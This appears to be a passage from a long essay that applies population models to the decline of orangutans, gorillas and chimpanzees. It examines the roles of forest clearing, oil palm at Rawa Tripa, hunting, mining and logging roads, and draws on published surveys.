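If only one condition holds, the population that satisfies it excludes the other. If neither holds, whichever population starts with a large enough lead wins.

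Suppose K₁ is 1,000, K₂ is 800, and the niches overlap heavily, with both coefficients at 0.9. Population 1 can always recover, because 0.9 × 800 is only 720, less than its limit of 1,000. Population 2 cannot recover, because 1,000 members of population 1 hold it back as much as 900 of its own would, and the area has room for only 800. Population 2 therefore dies out, although alone it would have grown nearly as large as population 1.

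Now let the overlap be low, with both coefficients at 0.2. Population 2 faces the equivalent of only 200 of its own members, so both conditions hold. The populations settle at sizes where neither is changing. For population 1, that size is (K₁ − α₁₂K₂) / (1 − α₁₂α₂₁) = 875, and the matching formula gives 625 for population 2. The total of 1,500 is more than either could reach alone, because each uses resources that the other leaves.

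A coefficient of 0.2 is plausible. *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers* uses genetic data to estimate about that level of competition between early farmers and hunter-gatherers in central Europe, where the two long coexisted. It also estimates that the farmers' effective population was three to seven times as large. Even with a coefficient this low, a population disappears once its rival's carrying capacity is more than five times its own. If the estimated population sizes are a fair guide to carrying capacities, the hunter-gatherers were close to that limit.

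Gause's coefficients, 1.64 and 0.61, are the ratios of his two carrying capacities. This puts his tubes exactly on the boundary between exclusion and coexistence, where any mixture of the two species that used up the food could have persisted. But his daily sampling removed a tenth of each species' volume, and *P. aurelia* made up the loss faster because its growth rate was 1.12 a day, compared with 0.79 for *P. caudatum*. It therefore took over some of the food that *P. caudatum* had been eating.

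Neanderthals are a better candidate for competitive exclusion than apes, because Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008), in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, found that they and modern humans used similar niches. In 2016 William Gilpin, Marcus Feldman and Kenichi Aoki published a model in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that added culture to the Lotka–Volterra equations. In the model, a larger population innovates more, and a higher level of culture raises a population's carrying capacity. A small population with a higher level of culture can then displace a larger one, as Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues (2018) explain in *Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals*. This shows only that exclusion could have happened. Yirka (2016), in *Model suggests Neanderthal extinction occurred due to human cultural superiority*,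 lists disease, killing by modern humans and a changing climate as the leading alternatives. Climate alone seems a weak explanation, since Neanderthals had repeatedly recovered from earlier cold periods, and a simulation described in Popular Archaeology's *Supercomputer model simulations reveal cause of Neanderthal extinction* could reproduce their rapid disappearance only with competition. But Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, found that populations as small as the Neanderthals' might have died out from inbreeding, difficulty finding mates and bad luck, even without competition from modern humans.

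### Taking the land

People and apes eat some of the same wild fruit, and apes sometimes raid crops, but the competition coefficients between them would be close to zero. People displaced apes by cutting down the trees that bore the fruit and using the land for something else.

The Lotka–Volterra equations treat K as fixed, so they cannot represent this. The simplest remedy is to make K depend on land:

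K = d × A

A is the area of forest in square kilometres, and d is the number of apes that each square kilometre can support. If a forest covers 1,500 square kilometres and d is 0.67, the average density that Hadi and colleagues estimated for Sumatran orangutans, K is about 1,000. If planters clear half the forest, K falls to about 500, and if they clear nine-tenths, it falls to about 100. Both competition coefficients can stay at zero throughout, because the planters don't eat the orangutans' food.

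The measured density probably underestimates d. *Conservation Strategies for Orangutans*, a modelling study, assumes that past hunting has left nearly all orangutan populations below what their forests could support. Apes can also use logged forest and the edges of plantations, usually at lower density, so a fuller calculation would work out d × A for each kind of land and add up the results. *Capacity for recovery in Bornean orangutan populations* (Seaman, Voigt and colleagues, 2024) took this approach in a simulation of Borneo, with separate densities for each type of land cover and each of the island's three subspecies.

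An ecologist might treat forest clearance as competition, because land is a shared resource, and could choose a value of α so that each additional person subtracts the right number of apes. But we would learn little about the two species from that value, because it would depend on what people grow, how they grow it and what buyers in distant cities want. It could change within a year of a road being built. A plantation company with a small workforce can clear thousands of hectares, while a larger number of foragers may clear almost none. Counting people or comparing diets would not reveal this difference. Anyone who uses competitive exclusion to forecast how AI would affect humans also has to choose what the two are supposed to be competing for.

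### Adding killing

Hunting needs its own term, because it can reduce a population without changing the forest at all. Let m be the share of the apes that people remove each year, on top of natural deaths. With no competitor, the equation becomes:

dN/dt = rN × (1 − N/K) − mN

The population stops changing when its growth just replaces the animals killed, which happens when r × (1 − N/K) equals m. Rearranging this gives the number at which it settles:

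N* = K × (1 − m/r)

Suppose r is 0.02, so an uncrowded population grows by 2% a year. If people kill 1% a year, m/r is one half and the population settles at half its carrying capacity. In the forest of 1,500 square kilometres, 1,000 orangutans fall to 500 and stay there. If people kill 2% or more, the formula gives zero or a negative number, and the population declines to extinction. A forest ten times as large would also lose all its orangutans, because K does not affect whether the population survives.

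| Share killed each year | Long-run number in 1,500 km² of forest | Long-run number in 750 km² of forest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 500 |
| 0.5% | 750 | 375 |
| 1% | 500 | 250 |
| 1.5% | 250 | 125 |
| 2% or more | 0 | 0 |

Clearing half the forest and killing 1% a year each halve the population, and together they leave a quarter of it.

The decline is slow. If people kill exactly 2% a year, a population that starts at 1,000 still has about 330 animals after a century, because growth picks up as the forest becomes less crowded. At 3%, it has about 160 after a century and 50 after two. For decades, visitors would find a healthy forest with apes in it and might not realise that the population was dying out.

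The equation also understates the danger of hunting, since it assumes that hunters kill fewer apes as apes become scarce. If they kill a fixed number instead, the population can replace at most rK/4, or five animals a year in a forest that could hold 1,000. Killing six a year would eventually wipe out the population. Farmers who shoot apes to protect crops might not kill fewer as numbers fall, because a shrinking forest can push more of the survivors into their fields.

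### How slowly apes replace their dead

All these results depend on r, which is low because great apes have long intervals between births. For orangutans, Seaman and colleagues use a yearly birth probability of 0.1671, or one birth every six years. *State of the Apes* gives a longer average of 7.6 years. For the bonobos of Wamba, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, *Physical, behavioral, and hormonal changes in the resumption of sexual receptivity* reports a mean interval of 57.7 months, or just under five years. Gorillas give birth roughly every four to six years.

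The chimpanzee figure shows why such averages need care. *Human uniqueness?* calculates a birth interval of only 3.6 years from the ages at which wild females first and last give birth. *Beware of Primate Life History Data* explains that a mother whose infant dies stops suckling and so usually conceives again sooner. An average over all births can therefore be much shorter than the time it takes to raise a surviving infant, and population growth depends on the infants that survive.

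For orangutans, 2% a year is a reasonable upper limit on population growth. *Conservation Strategies for Orangutans* gives it as the maximum for a population under no outside threat, and adds that very few wild populations probably reach it. In the simulation by Seaman and colleagues, 45% of newborns are female, between 97% and 99% of young females survive each year, and more than 99% of females in their prime do. If females breed from about 13 into their forties, these assumptions imply growth of a little over 2% a year. Even with so few deaths, the population would take more than 30 years to double.

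Marshall, Lacy and colleagues, in *Orangutan population biology, life history, and conservation*, used population viability analysis, a type of simulation that estimates a population's chance of survival. According to *The historical range and drivers of decline of the Tapanuli orangutan*, their models showed that an extra 1% of deaths a year shrank orangutan populations in the best habitat and drove those in poorer habitat to extinction. This is worse than the simple formula predicts with r at 0.02, where a population losing 1% a year survives at half its size. One would expect this if r is lower in poor forest, because with r at 0.01, killing 1% a year is enough to wipe out the population.

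Seaman and colleagues simulated individual female orangutans through nine life stages on a detailed map of Borneo's forests. Removal in the model included killing orangutans and capturing them to move elsewhere, since a population loses a breeding female either way. They ran the model 50 times for each combination of subspecies, landscape and annual removal rate (0%, 1%, 2%, 4% or 10%). Rates above 2% undermined the populations' long-term viability and prospects of recovery.

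The apes' biology and more detailed models support the 2% threshold, but it is better read as an upper limit than a safe quota. Actual killing may be close to that limit. *Quantifying Killing of Orangutans and Human-Orangutan Conflict in Kalimantan, Indonesia* estimates from village interviews that people in Indonesian Borneo killed between 750 and 1,790 orangutans in a single year. That would be roughly 1% to 2% of the estimated population of about 100,000 on the whole island in 2015, although the two figures cover different areas and dates.

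African apes with shorter birth intervals may have a higher r. If it were 0.04, killing 1% a year would leave three-quarters of the population and the threshold for extinction would be 4%, which is still a small margin. Mitani, Abwe and colleagues report in *Future coexistence with great apes will require major changes* that apes can survive even in landscapes heavily altered by people if nobody hunts or harasses them. This fits the formula, in which losing some habitat shrinks the population, but killing at a rate above r eliminates it.

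### Chance, fragmentation and delay

The formula treats a population as a smooth quantity, which is unrealistic when only a few animals are left. At the birth rate that Seaman and colleagues use, a group of ten adult females would produce no daughters in nearly half of all years, whereas this would practically never happen in a group of a thousand. A small group can also lose several adults to one drought, fire or outbreak of disease, and its members may have trouble finding unrelated mates. Vaesen and colleagues proposed these same dangers for the Neanderthals. A population that settles at 20 animals in the formula could easily die out within a few generations.

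The formula also does not account for how the forest is divided. Fifteen separate blocks of 100 square kilometres have the same total K as one forest of 1,500, but each block holds only about 67 orangutans, and each population can die out independently. Because females tend to stay near their birthplace and rarely cross large rivers, *The historical range and drivers of decline of the Tapanuli orangutan* treats as negligible the chance that females from a neighbouring river basin would repopulate an empty forest. A block that lost its orangutans could therefore keep all its trees and its full carrying capacity but never have a breeding population again.

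Small fragments can still be useful. In the simulations by Seaman and colleagues, they served as stepping stones and increased the number of orangutans that settled away from the patch where they were born. Removing more than 2% of the animals each year weakened this benefit. A fragment where deaths exceed births can even reduce neighbouring populations, because animals keep moving in and dying there.

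Finally, clearing forest lowers K at once, but the population declines much more slowly. Suppose loggers clear half of the 1,500-square-kilometre forest and nobody kills an orangutan. K drops from 1,000 to 500, but with r at 0.02 the equation still gives about 720 animals after 25 years and 610 after 50. The actual decline could be faster if displaced animals starve, or slower if old adults survive in forest too poor to raise young. A survey soon after clearance will count more apes than the remaining forest can support for long.

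This makes encouraging reports from damaged forest hard to interpret. Seaman and colleagues cite studies in which orangutans survived and bred in fragmented landscapes for more than 20 years. Those studies are good evidence that orangutans can tolerate such landscapes, but females in the researchers' model can live to 55, so some of the animals studied could have been adults before the forest was broken up.

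## Farms, plantations and mines in ape forest

Clearing forest lowers the number of apes an area can support, even if nobody harms the animals. To measure how much of the apes' decline comes from clearing, researchers need two surveys of the same forest, years apart, and a record of where it was cleared. They have both for northern Sumatra. *Land-cover changes predict steep declines for the Sumatran orangutan* (Wich et al., 2016) used surveys that ended in 2011, and Hadi and colleagues surveyed many of the same places again between 2021 and 2023.

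### Sumatra from 2011 to 2023

The totals from the two studies, 14,613 and 11,694, are not directly comparable. The older one includes the Tapanuli orangutan, which biologists did not recognise as a separate species until 2017, and the official map of the range has changed since. Hadi and colleagues therefore fitted one model to the 259 lines from the older survey and another to their own 208. They used both to predict orangutan density on the same map of 17,796 squares, with the same assumptions about how many nests orangutans build and how long nests last. The estimated number of Sumatran orangutans fell from 13,846 in 2011 to 11,146 in 2023, a decline of 19.5%, or about 1.8% a year.

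The true decline may be smaller. The later teams found 37% fewer nests per kilometre, but Hadi and colleagues suspect that bad weather and a lack of time made the teams miss some. The method cannot correct for nests missed right beside the survey line, so missing them would lower the 2023 estimate and exaggerate the decline.

The table gives the result for the whole species and for six of its eight populations. The last column shows how many orangutans there would have been in 2023 if their numbers had fallen by the same proportion as the forest.

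| Population | Forest lost, 2011–2023 | Orangutans in 2011 | Orangutans in 2023 | 2023 number in step with forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Leuser | 4.4% | 5,893 | 4,634 | 5,634 |
| West Leuser | 2.9% | 5,499 | 4,729 | 5,340 |
| Trumon–Singkil | 10.5% | 1,295 | 1,077 | 1,159 |
| Batu Ardan | 8.8% | 556 | 332 | 507 |
| Tripa | 50.9% | 212 | 52 | 104 |
| Siranggas | 1.0% | 87 | 63 | 86 |
| All Sumatran orangutans | 4.7% | 13,846 | 11,146 | 13,195 |

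Hadi and colleagues report that forest loss explains 76% of the variation in population change among the eight Sumatran and three Tapanuli orangutan populations. Populations that lost more forest tended to shrink more, but the figure doesn't mean that clearing caused three-quarters of the decline. The species lost 4.7% of its forest and 19.5% of its members, so if its numbers had fallen in proportion to its forest, forest loss would account for only about a quarter of the decline.

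Even this pattern depends heavily on one place, Tripa. Running the same regression on the published figures without Tripa cuts the 76% to about 13%. Hadi and colleagues acknowledge that Tripa partly drives the result and that their teams never surveyed it. The result is also partly circular. The models behind the population figures use forest cover and forest biomass to predict where orangutans live, so some link between forest loss and estimated orangutan loss would appear whatever had happened to the animals.

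Hadi and colleagues suspect that killing, the pet trade and conflict with farmers also reduced the orangutans, especially in small, accessible forests such as Batu Ardan and Siranggas. The older survey did not cover those two forests systematically, so part of their apparent decline may come from better counting. East Leuser is stronger evidence because both surveys covered it with similar methods, and it ended up with a thousand fewer orangutans than expected from forest loss alone. Logging that thinned the forest may also have contributed, but the satellite measure records the removal of tree cover and would miss logging that left most of the canopy in place.

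### The missing half at Rawa Tripa

Rawa Tripa, a peat swamp on the west coast of Aceh province, lost half its forest between 2011 and 2023 and, according to published estimates, three-quarters of its orangutans. The forest figures imply a decline from about 185 square kilometres to 91. Dividing the orangutan estimates by these areas gives an estimated density that also halved, from 1.15 orangutans per square kilometre to 0.57.

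The density could plausibly have fallen for several reasons. CIFOR, a forestry research centre, describes four new nests in a two-hectare patch of trees surrounded by oil palm. To reach a bigger forest, the orangutans there would have to cross kilometres of open plantation, where people who regard them as pests might shoot them. Drainage canals and fires had probably also made some of the remaining forest poorer habitat.

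Some orangutans left Tripa alive. In August 2017, conservationists tranquillised a male in a strip of forest too close to a plantation and took him to Jantho, elsewhere in Aceh, where they were establishing a new wild population, as photographs in the Daily Herald show. Hadi and colleagues exclude Jantho from their totals, so they would count him as lost even if he thrived there. Captures probably explain little of the species' decline of about 2,700, though, since government records for Aceh and North Sumatra list only 319 orangutans in rescues and conflict cases between 2012 and 2024.

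All these explanations assume that the density really halved, and nobody knows whether it did. Hadi and colleagues could not get permission to enter the swamp, so the figure of 52 comes entirely from their model. The figure of 212 is also a prediction, from an older model. Climate and elevation were among the strongest predictors in that model, but in the newer one neither is statistically significant, while forest structure and peat are. Hadi and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to changes in the underlying data, so some of Tripa's estimated loss could come from the change of model.

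The number of orangutans in 2023 could even have been above 104. Adult orangutans live for decades, and those that survive clearing may crowd into whatever forest remains. A model that predicts density from habitat doesn't account for this crowding. Satellite images clearly show that half the forest was lost, but the loss of three-quarters of the orangutans is a guess that a ground survey could easily prove wrong.

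Most of the damage at Tripa came before 2011, whatever the right number is. Mongabay's *Tripa's Trials* cites an estimate of 60,000 hectares of untouched swamp forest and at least 3,000 orangutans in the late 1980s. That density would be at least five per square kilometre, over four times the highest average for any population in the recent survey. Conservationists regarded Tripa as exceptionally rich in orangutans, but the old figure may also be too high.

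### How the swamp became worth draining

Peat swamps are waterlogged and poor in nutrients, so farmers long had little use for them. In *Apes and Agriculture*, a review of farming across the ranges of all the great apes, Meijaard, Unus and colleagues note that nobody farmed these forests until modern drainage made it possible. They think the swamps probably also sheltered orangutans from hunters.

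Ruysschaert and Hufty (2018), in *Building an effective coalition to improve forest policy*, name three long-established villages on Tripa's rivers. Local people took fish, timber and rattan from the swamp, and in the 1930s Dutch colonial planters grew rubber and oil palm around its edges. But Tata, van Noordwijk and colleagues (2014), who studied whether international payments for avoiding carbon emissions could save Tripa's forest, report that little happened in the swamp itself before the 1990s.

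The government granted the first right to plant oil palm there in 1985, and by the end of the 1990s five companies held permits covering the whole swamp. A state programme brought in settlers from more crowded islands, who supplied some of the labour. The companies dug canals to drain the peat, and between 1994 and 1999 about 40% of the forest disappeared.

As fighting then grew between the Indonesian government and Aceh's independence movement, most of the settlers fled, the companies abandoned their plantations and forest began to grow back. Tata and colleagues estimate that carbon dioxide emissions from clearing in and around Tripa fell from 2.2 million tonnes a year in the early 1990s to 0.9 million in 2001–2005. The two sides made peace after the tsunami of December 2004, and the companies returned. Emissions doubled, and oil palm spread by 3,300 hectares a year between 2005 and 2009,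 the fastest rate in the record.

Oil palm spread quickly because it was profitable. CIFOR-ICRAF's *Economics versus conservation* calculates that a hectare of smallholder oil palm at Tripa would yield a discounted profit of about 88 million rupiah over 25 years, or more than $9,500 at 2010 exchange rates. That was over four times the return from cocoa grown under trees and about forty times the return from irrigated rice. A day's work on oil palm also paid three times as much as a day's work on cocoa. Growers had mills within reach and a world market for the oil as food and fuel.

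The law should have made clearing difficult. Indonesian rules protect peat more than three metres deep, and the peat at the centre of each of Tripa's three domes is deeper than that. A 1998 presidential decree also included the swamp in the Leuser Ecosystem, a 2.6-million-hectare conservation area. But officials had classed the land as open to "other uses", and the companies held permits from the central government. Villagers who claimed the land by custom had no such document. Twenty-one villages petitioned the government for help regaining control of the area and conserving the remaining forest, while some richer local farmers were planting oil palm in it themselves.

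Campaigners did win one important case. In August 2011, the governor of Aceh signed a permit for 1,605 hectares of new plantation on peat that a national moratorium was supposed to protect. An environmental group sued, and in 2012 an appeal court told the next governor to cancel the permit. In a separate case, the courts ordered the company to pay 366 billion rupiah, about $28 million, for burning the forest. Ruysschaert and Hufty call the outcome a success story in which campaigners halted and reversed deforestation. Ruysschaert had worked for one of the conservation groups involved.

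That description fits one site, but not the whole swamp. The company had cleared about 90% of the forest block by the time CIFOR-ICRAF described the case in 2012, and it had paid none of the money by August 2017. Hadi and colleagues measured 9,412 hectares of forest loss at Tripa between 2011 and 2023, nearly six times the area of the cancelled permit. Rainforest Rescue, a campaign group, reports that one of Tripa's two districts lost 609 hectares of swamp forest between 2022 and April 2024.

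Oil palm may not last on drained peat, because the peat shrinks and rots. Tata and colleagues cite measurements showing that it sank 1.4 metres in the first five years and about five centimetres a year after that. Near the coast, salt water eventually makes the soil too salty for any crop. By then the swamp forest and its orangutans would be gone.

Tripa is a very clear example of a refuge from people that depended on the land having little commercial value. The swamp became dangerous to orangutans without any change in people's attitudes toward them. The only real respite came when a civil war made the land useless to planters for a few years.

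### Borneo's larger losses

In *Global demand for natural resources eliminated more than 100,000 Bornean orangutans* (2018), Voigt, Wich and colleagues estimate that Borneo lost over 100,000 orangutans between 1999 and 2015. About 100,000 remained in 2015, which suggests that the population at least halved in 16 years.

The paper's figure is hard to reconcile with the annual losses of 2–3% that Hadi and colleagues cite for Borneo. At those rates, a population that ended at 100,000 would have started at 138,000 to 163,000, a loss of about 40,000 to 60,000 animals. The paper's larger figure requires a fall of more than 4% a year. Both figures describe a severe decline, but the number lost is less certain than the paper's title implies.

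Plantations account for only part of the orangutans' decline. Voigt and colleagues' findings agree with other evidence that hunting is a major cause, according to a summary by TABLE, a research group that studies food systems. Forest clearing also began well before 1999, and *Using Deep Learning to Automate Orangutan Nest Detections on Aerial Images* reports that all three orangutan species have declined by more than 80% over about 75 years.

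Ape numbers have declined less where the forest remained. In the Malaysian state of Sabah, *Changes to Sabah's orangutan population in recent times* compares aerial surveys from 2002–2003 and 2014–2017 and finds that the large interior populations were stable. Some of their forest had never been logged, and in the rest loggers worked under rules meant to keep it productive. This is good evidence that orangutans can survive careful logging, which leaves them a forest, but not the replacement of that forest by a plantation.

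Clearing has also slowed. *Apes and Agriculture* attributes this to better control of the palm oil industry and suggests that the remaining orangutan habitat may be stabilising in some areas. But about half the orangutans in Indonesian Borneo live outside protected areas, and a rise in the price of palm oil could make clearing their forest attractive again.

### One storm in Batang Toru

The Tapanuli orangutan is the clearest example of a species that has lost most of its range and could lose much of the rest as an unintended effect of human land use. Its 716 known survivors live in about 1,000 square kilometres of Batang Toru, in three groups of 514, 159 and 43 separated by rivers, roads and farmland. A hydroelectric project, a gold mine and expanding farms threaten to divide or shrink this forest further.

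In late November 2025, Cyclone Senyar brought six days of extreme rain to northern Sumatra. Hadi and colleagues cite a satellite estimate that landslides destroyed about 8,300 (±1,760) hectares of forest in the western block of Batang Toru. That is more than all the deforestation recorded across Batang Toru between 2000 and 2023, according to the University of Queensland's *Multiple threats endanger the world's rarest great ape*.

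The estimated 58 deaths, which were projected from the satellite analysis rather than counted, would amount to 8% of the species. Biologists think that losing even 1% a year beyond natural deaths could drive the species to extinction, so the storm may have caused as many deaths in a week as eight years of losses at that rate.

The same landslides would have mattered far less to a species with more land. The 8,300 hectares are about 12% of the western group's range, but only 0.5% of the Sumatran orangutan's range in the Leuser Ecosystem. Farmers, hunters and planters had helped to reduce the Tapanuli orangutan's range so much that a single storm could hit a large share of it. That range may be slightly larger than the survey suggests, because Mongabay reports that researchers have since found another cluster in a peat swamp about 32 kilometres away.

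### Small fields in Africa

African apes lose most of their land to families growing food. *Apes and Agriculture* identifies subsistence farming as a leading cause of forest loss in the range of every African ape for which it has data. The typical field is smaller than 0.64 hectares, less than a football pitch. The main food crops are cassava, maize and rice, and cacao is important in West Africa and Cameroon. Between 2010 and 2021, the combined area under cassava in sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia grew by 47.5%, slightly faster than the area under oil palm, though campaigners have given cassava much less attention. The review cites a forecast that cassava will cause three-quarters of future deforestation in Bandundu, in the western Democratic Republic of Congo.

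The review estimates that about 97 million people live in great ape ranges, roughly 100 for every ape, most of them in chimpanzee ranges. The Sumatran orangutan's mapped range holds only about 16,500 people, fewer than two per orangutan, yet the species lost a fifth of its population in 12 years. Within Sumatra, orangutans are scarcer where more people live, but having few people nearby did not protect them from companies that could bring in money, machinery and workers.

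Small farms are harder to control than plantations. Campaigners can shame a palm oil company or take it to court, as happened at Tripa, but they can't do the same with millions of households. Many of these households have little choice. In 2020, about 21% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were undernourished, and at current rates the Congolese population could double in about 25 years. Official boundaries often fail to keep farms out. In Côte d'Ivoire, a survey of 23 national parks and forest reserves found cacao growing in 20. Most of the apes live outside protected areas, including 83% of West Africa's chimpanzees and about 80% of the central chimpanzees and western gorillas.

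Economic growth might eventually slow deforestation, but many apes could disappear first. The review cites research that found deforestation rises with income until a country reaches about $3,000 per person, then declines. Another study found that ape densities start to fall at lower incomes, between about $500 and $2,500 per person, partly because of poaching.

Oil palm plantations could still clear ape forest in Africa as they did on Sumatra. Serge Wich and colleagues, in *Will Oil Palm's Homecoming Spell Doom for Africa's Great Apes?* (2014), found that about 42% of the African apes' range is suitable for oil palm. Outside protected areas, the figure is about 40%. Suitable land may not be profitable, since a plantation also needs roads, mills, workers and a secure permit. But Tripa, on Sumatra, had the right soil and climate for decades before anyone planted oil palm there, and its forest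 was cleared quickly once the other conditions were in place.

Mines take much less land than farms. In *Threat of mining to African great apes* (2024), Jessica Junker and colleagues compared a map of existing and planned industrial mines with estimates of ape density. They drew a 10-kilometre zone around each site for direct effects such as noise and habitat loss, and a 50-kilometre zone for indirect effects such as new roads and settlement. Up to a third of Africa's great apes, nearly 180,000 animals, live within these zones.

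This measures exposure and does not forecast deaths. An ape 40 kilometres from a mine may never meet anyone who works there. But mining companies go where the ore is, which can be in hills or remote forest that no farmer wanted. Junker and colleagues found no ape survey data for 97% of the mining areas, so nobody can say how the apes there have fared.

### Living among the crops

Some apes live on land that people already use. *Apes in Space* (Campbell-Smith, Campbell-Smith and colleagues, 2011) reports a 24-month study of an isolated group of Sumatran orangutans in a mixture of degraded forest, rubber smallholdings and oil palm. Chimpanzees at Bossou, in Guinea, walk through a village and take papayas. In Malaysian Borneo, orangutans persist in small patches of forest between oil palm estates. These cases count against the warning, at least if it means that a niche must end as soon as someone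 finds a use for the land.

Farmland can sometimes provide enough food for apes. Crops can be more nutritious than wild fruit and easier to reach, and some apes learn which ones are edible and how to move through farmland. Orangutans eat the fruit and young shoots of oil palm, and both chimpanzees and orangutans travel through plantations. They still need some forest, with fragments close enough together for them to move between.

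Serge Wich told The Leakey Foundation that orangutans can survive to some extent in a mixture of forest, plantation and logged land, but only if people don't kill them. People seem more willing to leave apes alive when the apes cost them little. In Cantanhez National Park in Guinea-Bissau, chimpanzees eat the fleshy part of the cashew fruit and leave the nut, which farmers sell. In the oil palm districts of Malaysian Borneo, the better-off residents generally don't worry about what orangutans eat. Gorillas that damage plantains or cacao cause greater losses, which a poor family may be unable to absorb.

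*Apes and Agriculture* finds good examples of coexistence mainly where local people are fairly prosperous and the forest is no longer shrinking, or where a long-running conservation programme or tourism brings in money. It is pessimistic overall and finds few cases in which farming and apes both benefit. Some ecologists would rather keep the two apart by growing more food on existing farmland and leaving large forests alone. This seems better for wildlife in the short term, but isolated reserves can lead to inbreeding, and higher yields sometimes encourage farmers to clear more land.

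The apes that live among crops do not quite fit either the warning or the comfort. People have found a use for their land, and in many cases nobody is paying to protect them. They live on what farming leaves over, and survive there because their neighbours lose little by tolerating them. A change of crop, a bad harvest or the arrival of less tolerant settlers could end this arrangement.

It is also unclear whether these populations can last, because some of the orangutans may be long-lived survivors from before the planters came. The Sabah surveys are one of the few direct checks. Estimated numbers stayed level in the interior but fell at Tabin and Kulamba, in the east of the state, where extensive oil palm surrounds the forests.

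## Logging roads, hunting and disease in forest that still stands

Apes can disappear from forest that nobody has cleared. In an "empty forest", the trees still stand but the large animals are gone or rare, usually because of hunting. Such a forest looks like any other on a satellite image, which misled people estimating ape numbers in western equatorial Africa, the region from Cameroon to the Republic of Congo. A widely cited 1995 estimate of 110,000 gorillas was based on the assumption that they lived at a moderate density in all the region's forest. Gabon's apes seemed fairly safe because the country still had about 80% of its original forest.

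### Gabon between 1983 and 2000

In *Catastrophic ape decline in western equatorial Africa* (2003), Walsh, Abernethy and colleagues reported that Gabon had lost more than half its apes in 17 years. They compared a national nest survey from 1981–1983 with their own fieldwork from 1998 to 2002, when teams walked 261 kilometres of straight survey lines and 4,793 kilometres of looser reconnaissance routes. They counted groups of nests without separating gorillas from chimpanzees. For each period, they worked out how the number of nest groups per kilometre varied with distance from the nearest of Gabon's four main cities and from the nearest known human outbreak of Ebola. They used these relationships to estimate the number of nest groups per kilometre in every square kilometre of the country, then compared the averages for the two periods.

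The estimated decline was 56% (95% interval 35% to 70%), or 4.7% a year. Without an adjustment for smaller nest groups near Ebola sites, the estimate would be 46%. The true decline may have been larger, because the later teams went to places where they expected plenty of wildlife, while the 1980s survey covered the country more evenly.

Forest loss can explain only part of this decline. Gabon had lost a fifth of its original forest. Even if all of that loss had occurred during those 17 years, which it certainly had not, and ape numbers had fallen in proportion, they would have declined by only 20%. Distance from a city was by far the best predictor of where apes remained, accounting for 61% of the variation in nest groups. By 2000, healthy populations survived only in very remote areas.

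### From road to market

Walsh and colleagues blame commercial hunting that spread with mechanised logging for the decline in apes. Loggers in Central Africa mostly cut only selected trees, but they need roads to get the timber out. Villagers far from any road hunt mainly to feed themselves, because they have no good way to get meat to distant buyers. Logging roads give them a way to do this, and villages near these roads hunt much more intensively. Logging also brings customers, since company employees earn wages and eat more wild meat than the villagers do. Organised groups of hunters use the roads and logging vehicles to reach remote forest, including parks, and send the meat to towns and cities hundreds of kilometres away.

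The trade in wild meat is profitable because the price rises on the way to the city. Researchers recorded 80,528 sales at 11 Gabonese markets between 2000 and 2002. In remote villages, wild meat cost about a third as much as frozen chicken, beef or fish, but in Libreville, the capital, it cost 50% more than these foods. Most poor households in Libreville could no longer afford it, and smaller towns had probably become the main urban market.

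Apes are a small part of this trade. Of the 98 people the researchers interviewed in Libreville, 41 named gorilla as a meat they did not eat, and most hunters who shot apes were probably not meeting a particular demand for ape meat. This removes one of the usual limits on hunting, because hunters who make a living from more common animals can keep going into the forest after gorillas become too scarce to pay for the trip, and can shoot any they meet. The share of gorillas killed each year, m in the equation for a hunted population, then stays just as high when few are left. The sustainable yield of chimpanzee meat is also 10 to 50 times lower than that of the species hunters prefer, so a level of hunting that those species can withstand may wipe out the apes.

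Some hunters also sell live infants. They usually have to kill the mother to take one, so a single sale can remove a breeding female from the population as well as her young. *Tracing the origins of rescued chimpanzees reveals widespread chimpanzee hunting in Cameroon* reports that the number of chimpanzees in African rescue centres rose markedly in the decade before 2010. Every country with wild great apes bans killing, capturing or trading them, according to a report to CITES, the treaty body that regulates international trade in wildlife.

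The Gabon study had no map of hunting and did not include roads in its model, which is the weak point in the case against logging roads. It used distance from a city as a proxy for hunting, and the market data supplied a plausible mechanism. A larger study later tested the effect of roads directly.

### Roads with and without guards

*Guns, germs, and trees determine density and distribution of gorillas and chimpanzees* (Strindberg, Maisels and colleagues, 2018) combined 82 nest surveys made between 2003 and 2013 at 59 sites in Cameroon, the Central African Republic, Equatorial Guinea, Gabon and the Republic of Congo. Survey teams walked 8,700 kilometres and recorded more than 20,000 nests. Unlike the Gabon study, this one separated western lowland gorillas, which make up nearly all the world's gorillas, from central chimpanzees, which make up about a third of all chimpanzees. The researchers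 related nest density to roads, human population density, canopy height, past Ebola outbreaks, whether local people ate apes and whether guards protected the site.

Roads had opposite effects on gorillas depending on whether the forest was guarded. In unguarded forest, the model predicts 55% more gorilla nests 25 kilometres from a road than half a kilometre from one. In guarded forest, gorillas were more common nearer the road, probably because they like the herbs that grow where loggers have opened the canopy. The harm seems to come much more from hunters who use the road than from the road itself. Governments and companies may have put guards where gorillas were already plentiful, which would exaggerate the benefit of guarding, but that alone doesn't easily explain why the effect of roads reverses.

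In northern Congo, *Monitoring Great Ape and Elephant Abundance at Large Spatial Scales* found that chimpanzee density increased with distance from open roads for 15 to 20 kilometres, while roads made little difference to gorillas. Logging can also harm chimpanzees without any hunting, because it removes fruit trees they depend on. Strindberg and colleagues cite a study in which chimpanzees were much scarcer in logged than in unlogged forest, although nobody hunted in either. Gorillas cope better with logging, and *Abundance Annex* lists a stable population of more than 50,000 in one Congolese logging concession, Ngombe, in 2014.

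### More gorillas than expected, but a declining population

The 2018 study estimated that the region had 361,919 gorillas and 128,760 chimpanzees in 2013, higher than earlier estimates of 150,000 to 250,000 gorillas and 70,000 to 117,000 chimpanzees. But it also found that gorilla numbers had fallen by 19.4% since 2005, from about 449,300. This is an average net loss of 2.7%, or about 11,000 gorillas, a year.

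The new total can be higher even though the population fell, because it covers more of the range. Earlier totals made no allowance for apes living between the surveyed sites, so comparing the 1995 figure of 110,000 with the new one would wrongly suggest that gorillas had tripled during a period of steep decline. Strindberg and colleagues used their model to predict density across the whole range for both 2005 and 2013, which made the two years comparable. The land between protected areas is especially important because most of the apes live there.

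For the same reason, the new total does not contradict the finding that Gabon's ape population fell by more than half between 1983 and 2000. Even if more apes remained than anyone thought, there could have been more than twice as many in 1983.

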